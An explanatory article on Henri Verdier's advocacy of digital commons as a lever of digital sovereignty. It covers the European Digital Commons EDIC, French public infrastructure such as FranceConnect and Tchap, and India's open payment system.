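# Henri Verdier's advocacy of digital commons and public-interest digital infrastructure

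## Who Henri Verdier is and why he links digital commons to sovereignty

Henri Verdier is a French entrepreneur and former senior official who argues that a country has more control over its digital life when nobody can monopolise the software, data and standards it relies on. Digital commons, such as Wikipedia, the Linux operating system and the world map OpenStreetMap, are resources of this kind. A community produces, maintains and governs them together, and others may use them freely. Verdier wants governments to help pay for their upkeep because, in his view, they serve digital sovereignty, the ability of a state or society to make and enforce its own choices about the digital systems it depends on.

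Verdier was born in Toulouse in 1968, studied at the École normale supérieure and worked in business before entering public service. He started his first internet company in 1995. According to Polytechnique Insights' *Henri Verdier*, he founded and ran the publisher Odile Jacob Multimédia, directed innovation at the media group Lagardère Active and co-founded the data company MFG Labs. In January 2013 he took over Etalab, the French open data agency, where he played a key role in the country's open data movement, according to the Open Government Partnership's profile *Henri Verdier*. From 2015 to 2018 he headed the state's digital directorate, then called DINSIC and now Dinum, which coordinates the ministries' computer systems. He was France's ambassador for digital affairs from 2018 to 2025, and since October 2025 he has run the Inria Foundation, part of the national research institute for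 digital science.

### What makes Wikipedia a commons

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its owner can keep people out. A loaf of bread is both. By a common good, economists usually mean one that is rival but hard to keep people from using, such as fish in the open sea. Under this classification, Wikipedia is a public good, like street lighting, rather than a common good, because a million people can read the same article without using it up and nobody needs a password.

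In *Barbed wire on the Internet prairie*, which the French foreign ministry published in 2020, Benjamin Pajot concedes that the grid suits digital goods badly. Pajot explains that people kept the word "commons" to stress how a community manages the resource. The paper's criteria are freedom of use, a free licence on the code and data, a community that outsiders can join and where standing depends on contribution, and a shared name and logo. Open Future's *Policy Building Blocks for Digital Commons* gives a shorter list of distributed production, collective governance and shared stewardship. On Wikipedia, for example, volunteers write the articles and settle most of the rules, and the licence lets anyone copy and adapt the text if they credit it and pass on the same freedom.

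Digital goods are more or less non-rival by nature, because copying a file costs almost nothing. They are excludable only if someone chooses to restrict access with a password, a licence or a contract.

### From enclosure to dependence

Enclosure is the taking of a shared resource into exclusive private or state control. The term comes from England, where between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries large landowners fenced off heaths and pastures that peasant communities had managed together. Pajot sees the same thing happening on the internet, which began with shared protocols and decentralised governance. The large platforms built on top of it, then made it hard for newcomers to get in and for users to get out. Newcomers need resources that the platforms own, and users rely on services that work poorly with rival ones and hold ever more of their personal data.

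Pajot wrote the paper, not Verdier, though it cites a 2017 article on digital commons by Verdier and Charles Murciano. Verdier gave his own version of the argument to a parliamentary mission on digital sovereignty in October 2020. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 5* (2020) records him telling deputies that nine in ten smartphone apps are bound by terms set by Apple or by Google's Android, and that many also rely on PayPal, Facebook's login or Google Maps. Apps reach such services through an application programming interface (API), a defined way for one program to request data or services from another. The API's owner can change the terms overnight. In 2018 Google raised the price of its maps API, for some users a hundredfold, and Verdier, then head of the digital directorate, saw sub-prefectures (local offices of the central state) shut websites because they could not afford €3,000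 a year.

A commons helps most directly in this example. OpenStreetMap does much the same job as Google Maps, and no owner can raise the price of its data, although someone must still pay for the servers.

Verdier returned to parliament on 10 March 2026, this time under oath, as the first witness before a committee of inquiry into France's digital dependence. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 2* (2026), he describes espionage as systematic, saying that American law gives US agencies access to data under American jurisdiction and that in China spying is "a real national sport". He also recounted what Guillaume Poupard, a former head of the French cybersecurity agency, had told him. Poupard had advised the chief of a large listed company not to keep its data with Amazon because of the risk, and the man replied that Poupard had no proof. Free software lets a buyer inspect the code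 and choose where to run it, but it gives little protection against spying if the buyer runs it on an American cloud.

The third danger is disconnection. In 2020 Verdier said that a country others can instantly "unplug" is not sovereign. By 2026 he had an example in Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague.

The United States sanctioned Guillou in August 2025 over the court's arrest warrants for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and Israel's former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. As heise online reported in *How a French judge was digitally cut off by the USA*, Amazon, Airbnb and PayPal closed Guillou's accounts at once. Expedia cancelled bookings even for hotels in France, and cards on the Visa, Mastercard and American Express networks stopped working for him. Some banks outside the United States closed his accounts too. A European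 bank that the sanctions do not directly bind may drop a customer to protect its American business, according to Verfassungsblog (2025), a legal commentary site.

On 9 October 2026, the United States put the International Criminal Court itself on its sanctions list, with a six-month wind-down period. The Coalition for the International Criminal Court's *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026) warns that European banks and technology companies serving the court now risk penalties themselves. The European Union already has a possible remedy in its 1996 blocking statute, which can forbid European firms to comply with foreign sanctions. Guillou has asked for it, Verdier raised it at the hearing, and Reboul's *The Clock Is Ticking* (2026) urged the Commission to activate it before the wind-down ends. When asked about the statute on 4 December, the justice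 commissioner, Michael McGrath, gave no clear answer, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor*.

The Guillou case supports Verdier's diagnosis of the problem better than it supports digital commons as the solution. The judge lost access to payment cards, shops and hotel bookings, which no free encyclopaedia or map can replace, and the quickest protection available is legal. Some of the banks that dropped Guillou were not American, which supports Verdier's 2020 warning that French capital does not guarantee autonomy, because the legal or technical framework can still take away a firm's freedom to act.

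### Degrees of freedom

Verdier said in 2020 that working with free data is the best way to guarantee that the data stay accessible. OpenStreetMap, a digital commons, has a licence that would let contributors copy the whole database and carry on elsewhere if the body that looks after it sold out or turned hostile. A ministry that uses the map therefore does not need an owner's agreement to keep using it, and a threat to withdraw the data loses most of its force. The ministry can change supplier or supply the data itself. Verdier calls the commons part of the arsenal of sovereignty because they give the state this extra choice.

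Digital commons are only part of Verdier's approach to sovereignty. At the 2026 hearing, he named "at least four levers" and wanted France to use all of them: support for start-ups, national integration, regulation and open standards. An open standard is a published technical specification that anyone may implement, so that products from different makers work together. Verdier groups such standards with free software and the commons.

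Verdier values start-ups because he regards a competitive market as a reasonable form of autonomy in itself. A buyer with a hundred suppliers competing fairly does not depend on any of them. National integration means keeping a whole production chain under the country's control, as France does in defence. He prefers to regulate at the European level, citing Google News. Google shut the service down in Spain when that country tried to make it pay newspapers, but began to pay after the whole European Union legislated.

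Verdier attached a condition to the second lever, telling the deputies that "it is not enough to change the nationality of the tyrant." He meant that replacing an American monopoly with a French one would improve neither democracy nor the market. He used the line again when a deputy asked about Palantir, the American data-analysis company, whose contract with the French domestic intelligence service he called a mistake. He was willing to believe assurances that the sensitive data sit on machines cut off from the network, but he feared that a supplier could make itself indispensable and then threaten to leave. He hoped Europe would have the capacity to process data without creating its own Palantir.

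Verdier wants enough weight to negotiate as an equal, not self-sufficiency. In 2020 he described strategic autonomy as a third way between hegemony and protectionism behind a firewall. He said France could share this approach with Germany or Spain because it is not aimed at anyone. In 2026 he added that even the United States is not absolutely independent. When Donald Trump announced an extra tax on Chinese goods, Beijing threatened to raise the price of rare earths, and by Verdier's account the quarrel was over in three weeks.

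Verdier describes his practical aim as increasing "degrees of freedom", a phrase he prefers to long debates over the word sovereignty. He illustrates it with an example that doesn't involve digital commons. When he arrived at the digital directorate in 2015, a large cloud contract was about to go out to tender, and he knew that no French company would bid. He tried to add a clause requiring a test, before signature, that the state could leave the chosen service within fifteen days. His colleagues in government refused. This idea of sovereignty is modest and concrete, since the clause would have made the state somewhat freer even with an American supplier.

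### Who gains from open resources, and what they leave out

Google, Amazon and Microsoft can use any resource that is open to everyone, and they are often the best placed to profit from it, as Pajot acknowledges in a paper promoting the commons. Companies that contribute to Linux share research costs and have gained partial control over how the project is run. Google built Chrome, a proprietary browser, on the free code of Chromium and added functions that collect more personal data. Microsoft bought GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, for $7.5 billion. A large firm that funds open components can set standards and get first pick of recruits while appearing generous, which Pajot calls "common washing".

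One idea in the paper is a "reciprocal" licence, which would bar monopolists from using a commons unless they had first helped to fund it. This would deal with free-riding, but the commons would no longer be free for all to use.

Verdier's own example of Mozilla, the organisation behind the free browser Firefox, weakens his claim that no single actor can seize a commons. Mozilla was in his words "cannibalised" by Google, which supplied so much money and so many developers that Mozilla became wholly dependent on it. He told the deputies that a program is not protected just because it is free. His claim holds for code and data already published, which nobody can take back, but not for the people who maintain them, and a map that nobody updates soon stops being a useful alternative. Verdier concludes that the commons need steady public money and complains that they get very little. The European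 consortium for digital commons that he backed as ambassador took three years to negotiate and will have, he said, a few million euros.

Robin Berjon, who has worked on open source and open standards for almost thirty years, doubts that funding code would be enough. In *Digital Sovereignty*, Berjon locates power in infrastructure that is hard to replace, serves many different uses and is something people cannot do without. Whoever runs such a system sets its rules. Berjon argues that "open sourcing a search engine doesn't create a search competitor", because somebody still has to deploy it, fund it and get it in front of users. This is a serious problem for Verdier's argument as applied to search, app stores or social networks, but less so for maps and reference data, where a ministry can choose its own source.

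Open licences cannot remove every dependence on foreign technology. Verdier opened his 2026 testimony by listing hardware that France can no longer make and undersea cables, nearly 80 per cent of which, among new ones, are now laid by the large American platforms. Digital commons also depend on infrastructure that others own. Pajot notes that OpenStreetMap relied on a private French internet provider for hosting. For the cloud, Verdier recommends public purchasing and other support for French companies, which he considers technically as good as their rivals but worse at selling. Free software could reduce what ministries spend on licences. By his estimate, half of the roughly €4 billion that their computing departments spend each year goes on licences from suppliers such as Microsoft, SAP and Oracle.

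Verdier conceded in 2026 that free software, open standards and the commons do not allow France to control the whole system, but he said they stop a single actor from taking it over. Mozilla's case shows that this protection also depends on somebody continuing to pay the maintainers.

### The fear for the shared internet

People who run the internet's shared infrastructure worry instead that governments seeking sovereignty will damage existing commons. Berjon reports that some people in internet governance call sovereignty "the s-word" and associate it with a "splinternet" of separate national networks. *Sustaining the Commons in an Age of Digital Sovereignty*, Ibrahim's June 2026 paper for the RIPE NCC, the registry that hands out internet addresses in Europe, the Middle East and parts of Central Asia, argues that platforms and clouds rest on a thin layer of shared functions, made up of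 unique addresses, names, routing and common protocols. This layer works because the institutions in charge of it do a narrow job and stay neutral. A government may have good reasons to regulate where data are stored, but if it extends that policy to address registration, or replaces open standards with local variants, it weakens the layer that lets networks everywhere reach one another.

Ibrahim does not reject sovereignty. He proposes judging a measure by whether it increases meaningful choice while preserving interoperability, which is close to Verdier's idea of degrees of freedom. Verdier told the deputies in 2020 that France defends a free, open and unified internet, and that a split into regional networks would hurt growth and mutual understanding. He also gave an example of a state protecting the shared layer. When an investment fund tried to buy control of the .org domain, which many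 non-profit organisations use, the French government lobbied against the sale, and California's attorney general helped to stop it.

Many of his European colleagues were slow to believe that this was all France meant. Verdier recalled in 2026 that northern governments suspected a "Bonapartist temptation" and others thought France planned to censor the internet on the Chinese model, so French diplomats learned to say "strategic autonomy" instead of "sovereignty". The suspicion had some basis, as he had admitted in 2020 that France had perhaps too often invoked sovereignty to rescue struggling companies close to those in power. Of his four levers, national integration is the most likely to produce the protected monopolies and national chokepoints that Ibrahim fears, and open standards are the least likely, provided that governments adopt the ones the rest of the world uses.

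## The European initiative on digital commons, from 2022 to today

France used its presidency of the Council of the European Union in the first half of 2022 to propose that governments support digital commons together. It announced the plan on 7 February at a conference on digital sovereignty, according to Agence Europe's *'digital commons', 16 Member State task force will propose concrete measures*. The French presidency's *Declaration by the Presidency of the Council of the European Union* defined digital commons as non-rivalrous and non-exclusive digital resources with "shared production, maintenance and governance". It added Open Food Facts, a database of food products, to the usual examples.

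In December 2021, a serious vulnerability was disclosed in Log4j, a software component that records what a program does. Companies all over the world had built it into their products, but only a handful of people maintained it. The French presidency cited this as proof that Europe's security depends on communities with very few resources.

The initiative aimed to get governments to find national commons and open-source programs that could spread across Europe, and to use more of them in their own services. It also aimed to create a framework through which states could give staff or money to the most strategic commons, or help run them. Willing states were to form a working team and report in June. Sixteen other governments had already announced they would contribute, according to Open Future's *Vive les biens communs numériques!* (2022).

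In Open Future's *French Presidency report* (2022), Paul Keller calls Verdier, then France's digital ambassador, the driving force behind the initiative. Verdier promoted the initiative but was not its only author. The presidency issued the declaration, 19 governments and the Commission took part in the working team, and the resulting consortium belongs to its member states. Verdier told the Assemblée nationale in 2026 that he had "supported" the consortium's creation. By the time the Commission approved it in October 2025, he was moving to the Inria Foundation.

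### The four proposals of June 2022

The working team met for about four months, advised by people who ran European commons projects. It presented its report, *Towards a sovereign digital infrastructure of commons*, in Toulouse at the Digital Assembly of 21 and 22 June 2022. The report contains four proposals, the number given by both Keller and Commons Network's *French Digital Commons Proposal*. IDnext's *On 23 June 2022, a European working group presented the report* lists only three because it leaves out the European foundation, which Keller considers the most consequential of the four.

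The first proposal was a one-stop shop to direct communities to suitable funding and public aid. Some communities had told the French presidency that they needed legal and organisational expertise.

The team also proposed a call for projects to fund the most strategic commons. European support had come mainly through Next Generation Internet, a programme that funds open technologies as research and innovation. *A Strategic Agenda for Digital Commons* (Warso, Singh and Keller, 2025) credits the programme with useful experiments but finds its scale too limited. Research grants also end, whereas widely used software needs repairs for as long as people rely on it. The working team stressed that commons need support for maintenance as well as creation. France offered to fund both the one-stop shop and the call.

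The foundation was to make this support permanent. Its partial models were the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, and the Apache Foundation, which maintains Log4j. A European equivalent would help viable commons keep their services running, encourage security audits and advise governments on investing in software instead of just buying it. States, the Commission and the communities would govern it together. The team thought the hardest part would be winning the communities' trust, so it planned to write the rules with them.

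Under the last proposal, "digital commons first", public bodies would consider open-source software or open data before other options and contribute to developing what they used. This addressed the habit of treating software purely as a purchase, which leaves nothing for others to reuse. Keller found the idea too narrow because it dealt mainly with procurement. He wanted legislators to apply the same principle when they regulate, since they tend to write rules for a market and then treat projects like Wikipedia as exceptions.

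Seventeen member states supported the recommendations, including France but not the Czech Republic, which was about to take over the presidency and would have to carry the work forward.

### From a foundation to a consortium

The states eventually set up a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), an EU legal form that lets several member states build and run digital infrastructure together. The EU created this form in December 2022, after the team had reported, as part of its "Digital Decade" programme.

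Slides that Dorel prepared for OW2, an open-source association, give two reasons for choosing an EDIC: national initiatives were overlapping and too small, and governments had no instrument for running projects together. The slides also quote Ivan Bartoš, then the Czech deputy prime minister, who said in 2022 that Europe should think about creating an institution for the effort if it wanted to take the work seriously. An EDIC offered such an institution, led by the states rather than the Commission.

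At least three member states must apply for an EDIC, and the Commission checks the application before setting up the consortium by decision. The founders write most of its rules. The EDIC is then a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and its members are liable for its debts only up to what they have contributed.

The Finnish Government's memo to parliament, *Valtioneuvoston kirjelmä eduskunnalle Suomen liittymisestä eurooppalaiseen Digitaaliset yhteisresurssit -digitaali-infrastruktuurikonsortioon* (2025), describes the rules of the Digital Commons EDIC. Members pay an annual fee, commit themselves for the first two years, and vote in an assembly where a country's voting weight depends on its contribution. Observers pay nothing and have no vote. The Commission attends without a vote but has a limited veto over activities funded directly from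 EU programmes that it manages. The assembly appoints a director, who runs the consortium from day to day.

France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands applied to form the consortium on 8 July 2025. The European Commission set it up on 29 October, with its seat in Paris, through *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/2170* (2025). The official launch followed in The Hague on 11 December, according to NLnet's *Launch of the Digital Commons EDIC in The Hague* (2025). The formal procedure, from application to decision, took less than four months. Almost all of the delay since Toulouse came before the application, during the three years of negotiation with Brussels that Verdier complained about.

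Luxembourg has since become the fifth member. *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026), from the French digital directorate DINUM, lists seven observers: Slovenia, Poland, Hungary, Denmark, Austria, Finland and the Belgian region of Flanders. The European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026), published in June, confirms the five members but lists only Finland and Flanders as observers, with others still interested.

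Support has shrunk since 2022, whether or not observers are counted. Only four of the 17 states that backed the Toulouse report are full members, and eight, including Spain and Portugal, are not even observers. The legal form does not explain the decline, because 17 member states are full members of the EDIC for language technologies, which has the same form. Money may be part of the reason. Finland chose to be an observer and said it would consider full membership if it could find the €150,000 annual fee and if the project served its goals.

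### A few million euros

The published figures support what Verdier told the deputies in March 2026, that the consortium has modest means. *DC-EDIC as an anchor for digital commons stewardship* (Singh and Warso, 2026), a paper from Open Future, puts the budget for the whole initial phase at around €5.3 million, with about €2.5 million from the EU and €2.8 million from the members. French ministries spend about as much on software licences in a day, based on Verdier's estimate of €2 billion a year. Germany had committed €10 million a year to a national fund for open technology before the European working team first met.

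The Commission supports companies on a much larger scale. Kitson (2026) reports in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* that it proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund of about €50 billion in November 2026. The fund would buy stakes in European technology firms to keep them in Europe. A commons has no shares to sell, so equity funding can reach it only indirectly, through companies that use the commons and choose to contribute.

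The EDIC's first director, Laurent Rojey, started on 1 April 2026. He came from the French agency for local development, where he had set up a programme whose digital tools 27,000 municipalities now use. The consortium's first projects are a "100 Day Challenge" to build open-source components that work together, and a pilot of a European Sovereign Tech Fund. The pilot, run with Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, tests whether the German way of supporting critical open software would work at European level. The consortium also wants to speed up work on a shared digital workplace for civil servants, building on the French and German government suites, La Suite numérique and openDesk.

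Of the four proposals, the one-stop shop has survived best. In *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC to support sovereign European digital infrastructure* (2025), the European Commission promises one by 2027, online and in a physical location, with a hub of experts. It also promises a forum, an award and an annual report on the state of the commons. The one-stop shop would arrive five years after Toulouse, though it should have been among the easiest proposals to carry out.

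The call for projects has become more modest. The EDIC's task is to help communities obtain funding, and with €5.3 million it could not pay for much maintenance itself. The Sovereign Tech Fund pilot comes closest to the original idea, but a pilot does not give maintainers the regular income the working team had in mind.

The EDIC takes the place of the foundation and has several of its strengths. It has no end date, it can employ staff and hold assets, and software its members develop together will carry a free licence by default. The working team wanted the communities to govern the foundation alongside the states and the Commission, but in the EDIC only governments vote, and the assembly decides who sits on any advisory board. A project such as OpenStreetMap can advise the consortium, work with it and receive its help, but has no vote. More money would not correct this, and of all the changes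 since 2022 it fits least well with the idea of a commons, which its community is supposed to govern.

The EDIC cannot impose "digital commons first", since a consortium can advise public buyers but cannot bind them. The idea resurfaced in the Commission's technology sovereignty package of 3 June 2026, whose open-source measures Ibrahim also notes. The package includes a proposed law on cloud and AI with an article headed "Open source first". According to a summary by fermigier on Hacker News, CNLL, the French association of open-source businesses, welcomed the general direction but regretted that the Commission had weakened the leaked draft, including that article.

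### Why a free licence does not pay the maintainers

Verdier cited Mozilla's dependence on Google to show the deputies why funding matters, though he gave no figures. Anyone who distrusts Google's influence may copy Firefox's code and develop it independently of Google, but a browser needs constant work, and the licence does not provide its developers with another source of income. Verdier concluded that free software lasts only if it has an active community, continuous investment and enough money.

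Thousands of firms used Log4j but hardly any paid for it, whereas Mozilla relied on one very large backer. A commons needs several funders and should be able to survive the loss of any one of them. Public money helps, but a commons can also become dependent on a government. The EDIC faces a mild form of this risk because it weights votes by contribution.

Singh and Warso's proposed budget fits this reasoning. They want the EU and the member states each to provide 40 to 60 per cent of the EDIC's budget, with private and philanthropic money limited to 10 to 15 per cent and given no determining role. They ask for at least €4 million a year from 2028 to 2034, about €28 million in total, to pay only for coordination, governance and work on standards. Money for infrastructure would come from the proposed European Competitiveness Fund, for which the Commission wants €409 billion across all its fields.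 Warso and colleagues point out that the Commission's budget proposals do not explicitly mention digital commons or open source as a route to sovereignty. Supporters therefore still have to get them included during the negotiations.

### Plans to widen the EDIC, and a French programme beside it

France's AI and digital council (CIANum) wants to turn the EDIC into the European hub for digital commons. Six experts led the work on CIANum's *Souveraineté numérique*, among them Guillaume Poupard, the former cybersecurity chief whom Verdier had quoted to the deputies. *Digital Sovereignty*, the council's English summary, recommends that the consortium map existing projects so that countries stop duplicating one another's work, fund strategic commons that have already proved their value, and coordinate the community.

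The second job would change the EDIC most. Singh and Warso see the EDIC as a coordinator that helps set priorities for a European fund and leaves others to manage the money. CIANum would have it finance commons itself. This would bring it closer to the foundation of 2022, but to award grants it would need far more than €5.3 million and would have to decide which projects are strategic. Communities without a vote would have good reason to ask who makes that decision.

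In France, CIANum proposes a Digital Commons Factory. It would start from a map of the country's strategic dependencies, pick the software components most worth building, and bring together public bodies, companies and communities to develop and maintain them. Ariane, the new French authority for digital affairs and AI, would manage a dedicated fund for strategic projects. The council also wants public bodies to be the first to adopt the results.

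The Caisse des Dépôts, a French state-owned investor, has already begun something similar. On 1 July 2026 it launched EuroCommons, which brought together some 300 European organisations, including large software users and developers, according to inno3's *A first of July marked by the commons and sovereignty* (2026). They are forming eleven coalitions around needs such as office software, communications, identity and security. Each coalition is supposed to agree on its requirements and then move to open-source replacements together, in cycles of a few months.

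A company that leaves a proprietary supplier on its own bears all the cost and risk of the change. If dozens leave together, they can share the cost of improving the replacement, and its developers can count on having customers. In *EuroCommons*, the investor Caisse des Dépôts estimates that European organisations spend €264 billion a year on non-European digital technology, and that licence costs rise by an average of 10 per cent a year. Even a small part of that spending would far exceed the EDIC's budget. EuroCommons is part of an €18 billion strategic plan, but that figure covers the whole plan and does not show how much will reach the commons.

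EuroCommons and the EDIC could easily hinder each other, since both want to develop shared components and both work on office software. Singh and Warso list overlapping mandates among the main risks to the EDIC. The two efforts share some people. Aymeril Hoang, who directs EuroCommons, was one of the six experts behind the CIANum proposals, and his team works closely with Dinum. But according to Caisse des Dépôts' *Registration and contacts*, the Caisse has no formal agreement with Dinum or the other bodies it works with on the programme.

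The consultancy inno3, which took part in the launch and strongly supports it, worries about how such coalitions will treat existing open-source projects. A group of buyers that dislikes a project's owners can "fork" it, copying the code and developing its own version. European firms did this in March 2026 with Euro-Office, a fork of the office suite OnlyOffice. inno3 regards forking as a last resort that usually leaves everyone worse off, because it splits the developers and users. It also warns that users can take the software without contributing, or pay intermediaries to install it while the maintainers receive nothing. A coalition could then complete its migration and save on licences, yet still rely on a few volunteers to prevent another security failure like Log4j's.

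## Shared public infrastructure in France and India

Verdier was trying to change how the French state built its own systems well before he promoted commons abroad. The idea came from *L'âge de la multitude* (2012), his book with Nicolas Colin about the strategies of companies such as Google and Facebook. As he summarised it for the Assemblée nationale in March 2026, these companies open some of their assets so that outsiders will build on them, then keep part of the value the outsiders create. Google's search engine, for instance, draws on links that millions of people put in their web pages.

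The book ended by suggesting that the state could adopt the same strategy, which Verdier called the state as platform (État plateforme). The state would supply reusable data, identity services and APIs that others could build on. Verdier wanted the government to stop designing each system as a single large block and instead build small modules that many applications could share.

### From copied files to APIs

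When Verdier ran the digital directorate, he found offices working from a seventh-hand copy of Sirene, the national register of businesses, or of the social security directory, because getting the data directly was too complicated. Some of the data were six months old. With an API, an office's software queries the register whenever it needs an entry and receives the current version.

Verdier says the French state's APIs for business, personal and geographic data now exchange billions of pieces of data a week. NeGD, the Indian government's e-governance division, lists the French API catalogue in an international directory and reports more than 100 million calls and 10,000 organisations, for €2 million and three full-time staff. The cost is low, but ministries still have to pay for the registers behind the APIs.

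The directorate could encourage ministries to share data but had little power to require it. It does not recruit their computing staff or set their budgets, and its own budget of about €50 million is little more than 1 per cent of what those departments spend.

FranceConnect, which the state launched in 2016, is the best-known result of this approach. It lets people log in to an online service with an account they already have elsewhere, such as their tax office account. In that case, the tax office confirms who they are and FranceConnect passes the confirmation to the service, so they don't need another password. According to DINUM's *FRANCECONNECT+* (2023), a stricter version called FranceConnect+ has since 2021 covered sensitive tasks such as opening a bank account or reading medical records.

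Verdier also sees a public login as a way to keep private companies out of people's dealings with the state. He recalled his surprise that people in Britain could use a Facebook account to log in to some public services, including tax. Depending on the settings, Facebook could then collect information about the pages they visited and what they did there.

Verdier told the deputies that 40 million French people use FranceConnect every day, but DINUM counts 43 million users in total and 320 million logins a year. That is fewer than 900,000 logins a day, or about seven a year for each user. Verdier seems to have mistaken the total number of users for the daily number. FranceConnect is still a success, since it gives access to 1,800 online services.

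The state also pays companies to help run FranceConnect. BOAMP's *Prestations d'accompagnement au Support du produit FranceConnect* (2025), a notice in the official procurement bulletin, provides for up to €6 million over four years for outside support.

### What Tchap costs

Verdier helped to launch Tchap, an instant messaging service for French officials announced in 2018. He uses it to show that the state should sometimes improve free software instead of buying a commercial product. He told the deputies that Tchap now costs 11 cents a year per official, whereas the best offer when he ran the directorate was €20.

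Those two figures differ by a factor of about 180. Verdier put the gap at the time at about tenfold, which would mean Tchap then cost around €2 per official. He also admitted that the comparison was not completely honest, because it sets an offer from about ten years ago against a service that has since become stable.

Verdier did not say what the 11 cents per user includes. Multiplied by the two million officials who could use Tchap, it comes to €220,000 a year, enough for a few engineers. For only the 400,000 people who use it each week, the total is €44,000. The figure probably leaves out much of the staff time, since the directorate's own developers work on the code.

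Even so, a tenfold gap is good evidence that adapting free software was much cheaper than the offers the state had at the time. It does not show that a company would charge 180 times as much today, or that the state could make similar savings on more complicated software.

Tchap has also grown. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 25* (2026), Stéphanie Schaer, the head of the directorate, reports nearly 800,000 accounts and more than 400,000 regular users. Vie publique, a government information site, published an earlier count of 270,000 active users. Some of this growth came from government orders. The Premier ministre's circular *Renforcement de la sécurité des communications électroniques par messagerie instantanée* (2025) required administrations to deploy Tchap widely by 1 September 2025.

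Tchap runs on Matrix, an open standard for messaging. Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg and the German army have similar services that also use Matrix, so they can share improvements with France.

Controlling Tchap's code protects the French state from its suppliers, but not from someone who steals a password. Ticong (2026) reports in *France's Tchap Breach* that someone hijacked a Tchap user's account on 7 June 2026, and that an alleged hacker then said 650,000 messages and 73,000 accounts were exposed. Officials said that private chats remained protected and that the public rooms were never meant for sensitive exchanges.

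### India's payment system and the rickshaw drivers' app

Verdier believes India has achieved what he was aiming for in France. He admires its digital public infrastructure, meaning shared systems for basic functions such as identity and payments, run under public rules and open to competing services. He described it to the deputies as the work of a public and private community in Bangalore, the capital of a state governed by the opposition, rather than a government project.

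Verdier's main example is India's payment system. The state requires every bank to implement a set of free APIs, which any company can use to build an app that moves money between accounts at different banks. Verdier says more than 600 services compete this way. He says the system is inexpensive because it consists of API designs and rules, without large data centres, though the banks still need computers to process the payments.

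Verdier also said that Google has a majority of this market but owns neither the data nor the infrastructure, and so cannot shut out its competitors. He appears to be wrong about the majority. In 2024 PhonePe, an Indian company majority-owned by the American retailer Walmart, handled a little under half of the payments and Google Pay a little over a third, according to figures from the National Payments Corporation of India, which runs the system. The corporation announced in 2020 that no app should have more than 30 per cent, but it has repeatedly postponed the deadline for compliance.

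Two American-owned apps handled more than four-fifths of the payments, whereas Verdier has in mind a hundred competing suppliers. Open APIs allow competitors to enter the market but don't give people a reason to leave an app they already use.

His argument about control is stronger. The money stays in bank accounts, so a customer who leaves Google Pay can install another app and pay the same shops from the same account. If the United States ordered Google to cut off an Indian judge, as American companies cut off Nicolas Guillou, the judge could switch to another app. Replacing both leading apps at once would be much harder, because their competitors would suddenly have to handle most of the country's payments.

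Verdier's other Indian example is an app for ordering a rickshaw in Bangalore. The drivers, he said, wondered why they should give Uber 40 per cent of their income when they could have their own app. Their union ordered one from a small local company for about €5,000. The price was so low because the company could use Beckn, an open standard for describing journeys, identities, transactions and bank accounts. The developers did not have to invent a way for the app to exchange this information with other systems. Verdier's figure excludes the work on Beckn, which somebody else had to fund.

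India's approach to privacy also impressed him. On his first visit, people told him they admired the principle behind Europe's data protection law, that data should circulate with the user's consent, but were surprised by the paperwork it created for companies. They preferred to build a shared system through which users could give consent, withdraw it and see how it had been used.

Verdier does not think the state should build everything. He reported three conditions under which the Indian designers consider public intervention legitimate:

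- A monopoly might otherwise capture the market.
- An innovation benefits so many people that public funding is simpler than charging each of them. Digital identity is the example, since a fee for every identity check would create an enormous number of tiny payments.
- An intermediary between two groups might be dishonest. Verdier cites Uber, which can take a commission from both driver and passenger without making clear which of them it works for.

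Beyond these cases, the state should leave innovation to the market. FranceConnect clearly meets the condition on wide benefit. Tchap fits less well, because officials who message one another have no dishonest intermediary between them, and several companies could supply the service. Schaer instead defends it by arguing that the state must control the tools it needs to keep working in a crisis. That argument is reasonable for a messaging service but weaker for spreadsheets.

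### Who pays for the code underneath

Christophe Masutti draws a very different lesson from Tchap in *Communs numériques et souveraineté*. He defends free software and agrees that building on it is by far the best way to escape dependence on foreign multinationals, but he argues that public contracts are exhausting the communities that produce it. In tenders, software made by volunteers, co-operatives and small companies competes with the products of multinationals, whose finances are much more secure. The state then pays for the features it ordered and leaves others to maintain the shared code underneath.

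Tchap's server software, Synapse, comes from Element, a company that also helps develop Matrix. The French digital directorate hired Element to support, secure and improve Tchap. Masutti explains that under the logic of public procurement, the buyer has no obligation to pay for the development of Matrix itself. Other governments and large companies had signed similar contracts.

At the end of 2023 Element moved Synapse from the Apache licence, which let companies keep their changes to the code private, to the AGPL, which requires them to share those changes on the same terms. Element said it wanted governments and commercial suppliers that relied on the software to help with the costs, by publishing their changes or arranging an exception to the licence.

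Masutti acknowledges that the French directorate's staff contributed a great deal to Synapse and to Matrix apps, often through their personal accounts. The licence change is therefore stronger evidence that Element's customers as a group were paying too little than that France was. It still casts doubt on Tchap's low price, because Element and the Matrix community may have borne some of the cost.

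Schaer's testimony partly answers him. She said the directorate supports the Matrix foundation, though she gave no amount, and that since 2023 any state investment in a commons has gone into the shared version. inno³'s *Open to last* (2025) proposes a more general division of labour, in which the public sector funds critical maintenance, communities innovate and companies make the results widely available.

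Masutti wants the people who maintain a commons to take part in public decisions about it, not just receive money. Otherwise, he argues, the state alone decides what the general interest requires and treats communities as its contractors. Neither Tchap nor the EDIC, where only governments vote, gives maintainers that power.

### Should the state build or buy?

French software companies complain that the state has become their competitor. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 32* (2026), Alain Garnier, head of the software company Jamespot, says that a public programme launched in 2022 selected Jamespot, Wimi and Interstis to develop alternatives to Microsoft's office software. The state then began building its own tools, LaSuite. Garnier says this destroys the French industry, because the state spends money on software it cannot export instead of helping companies grow.

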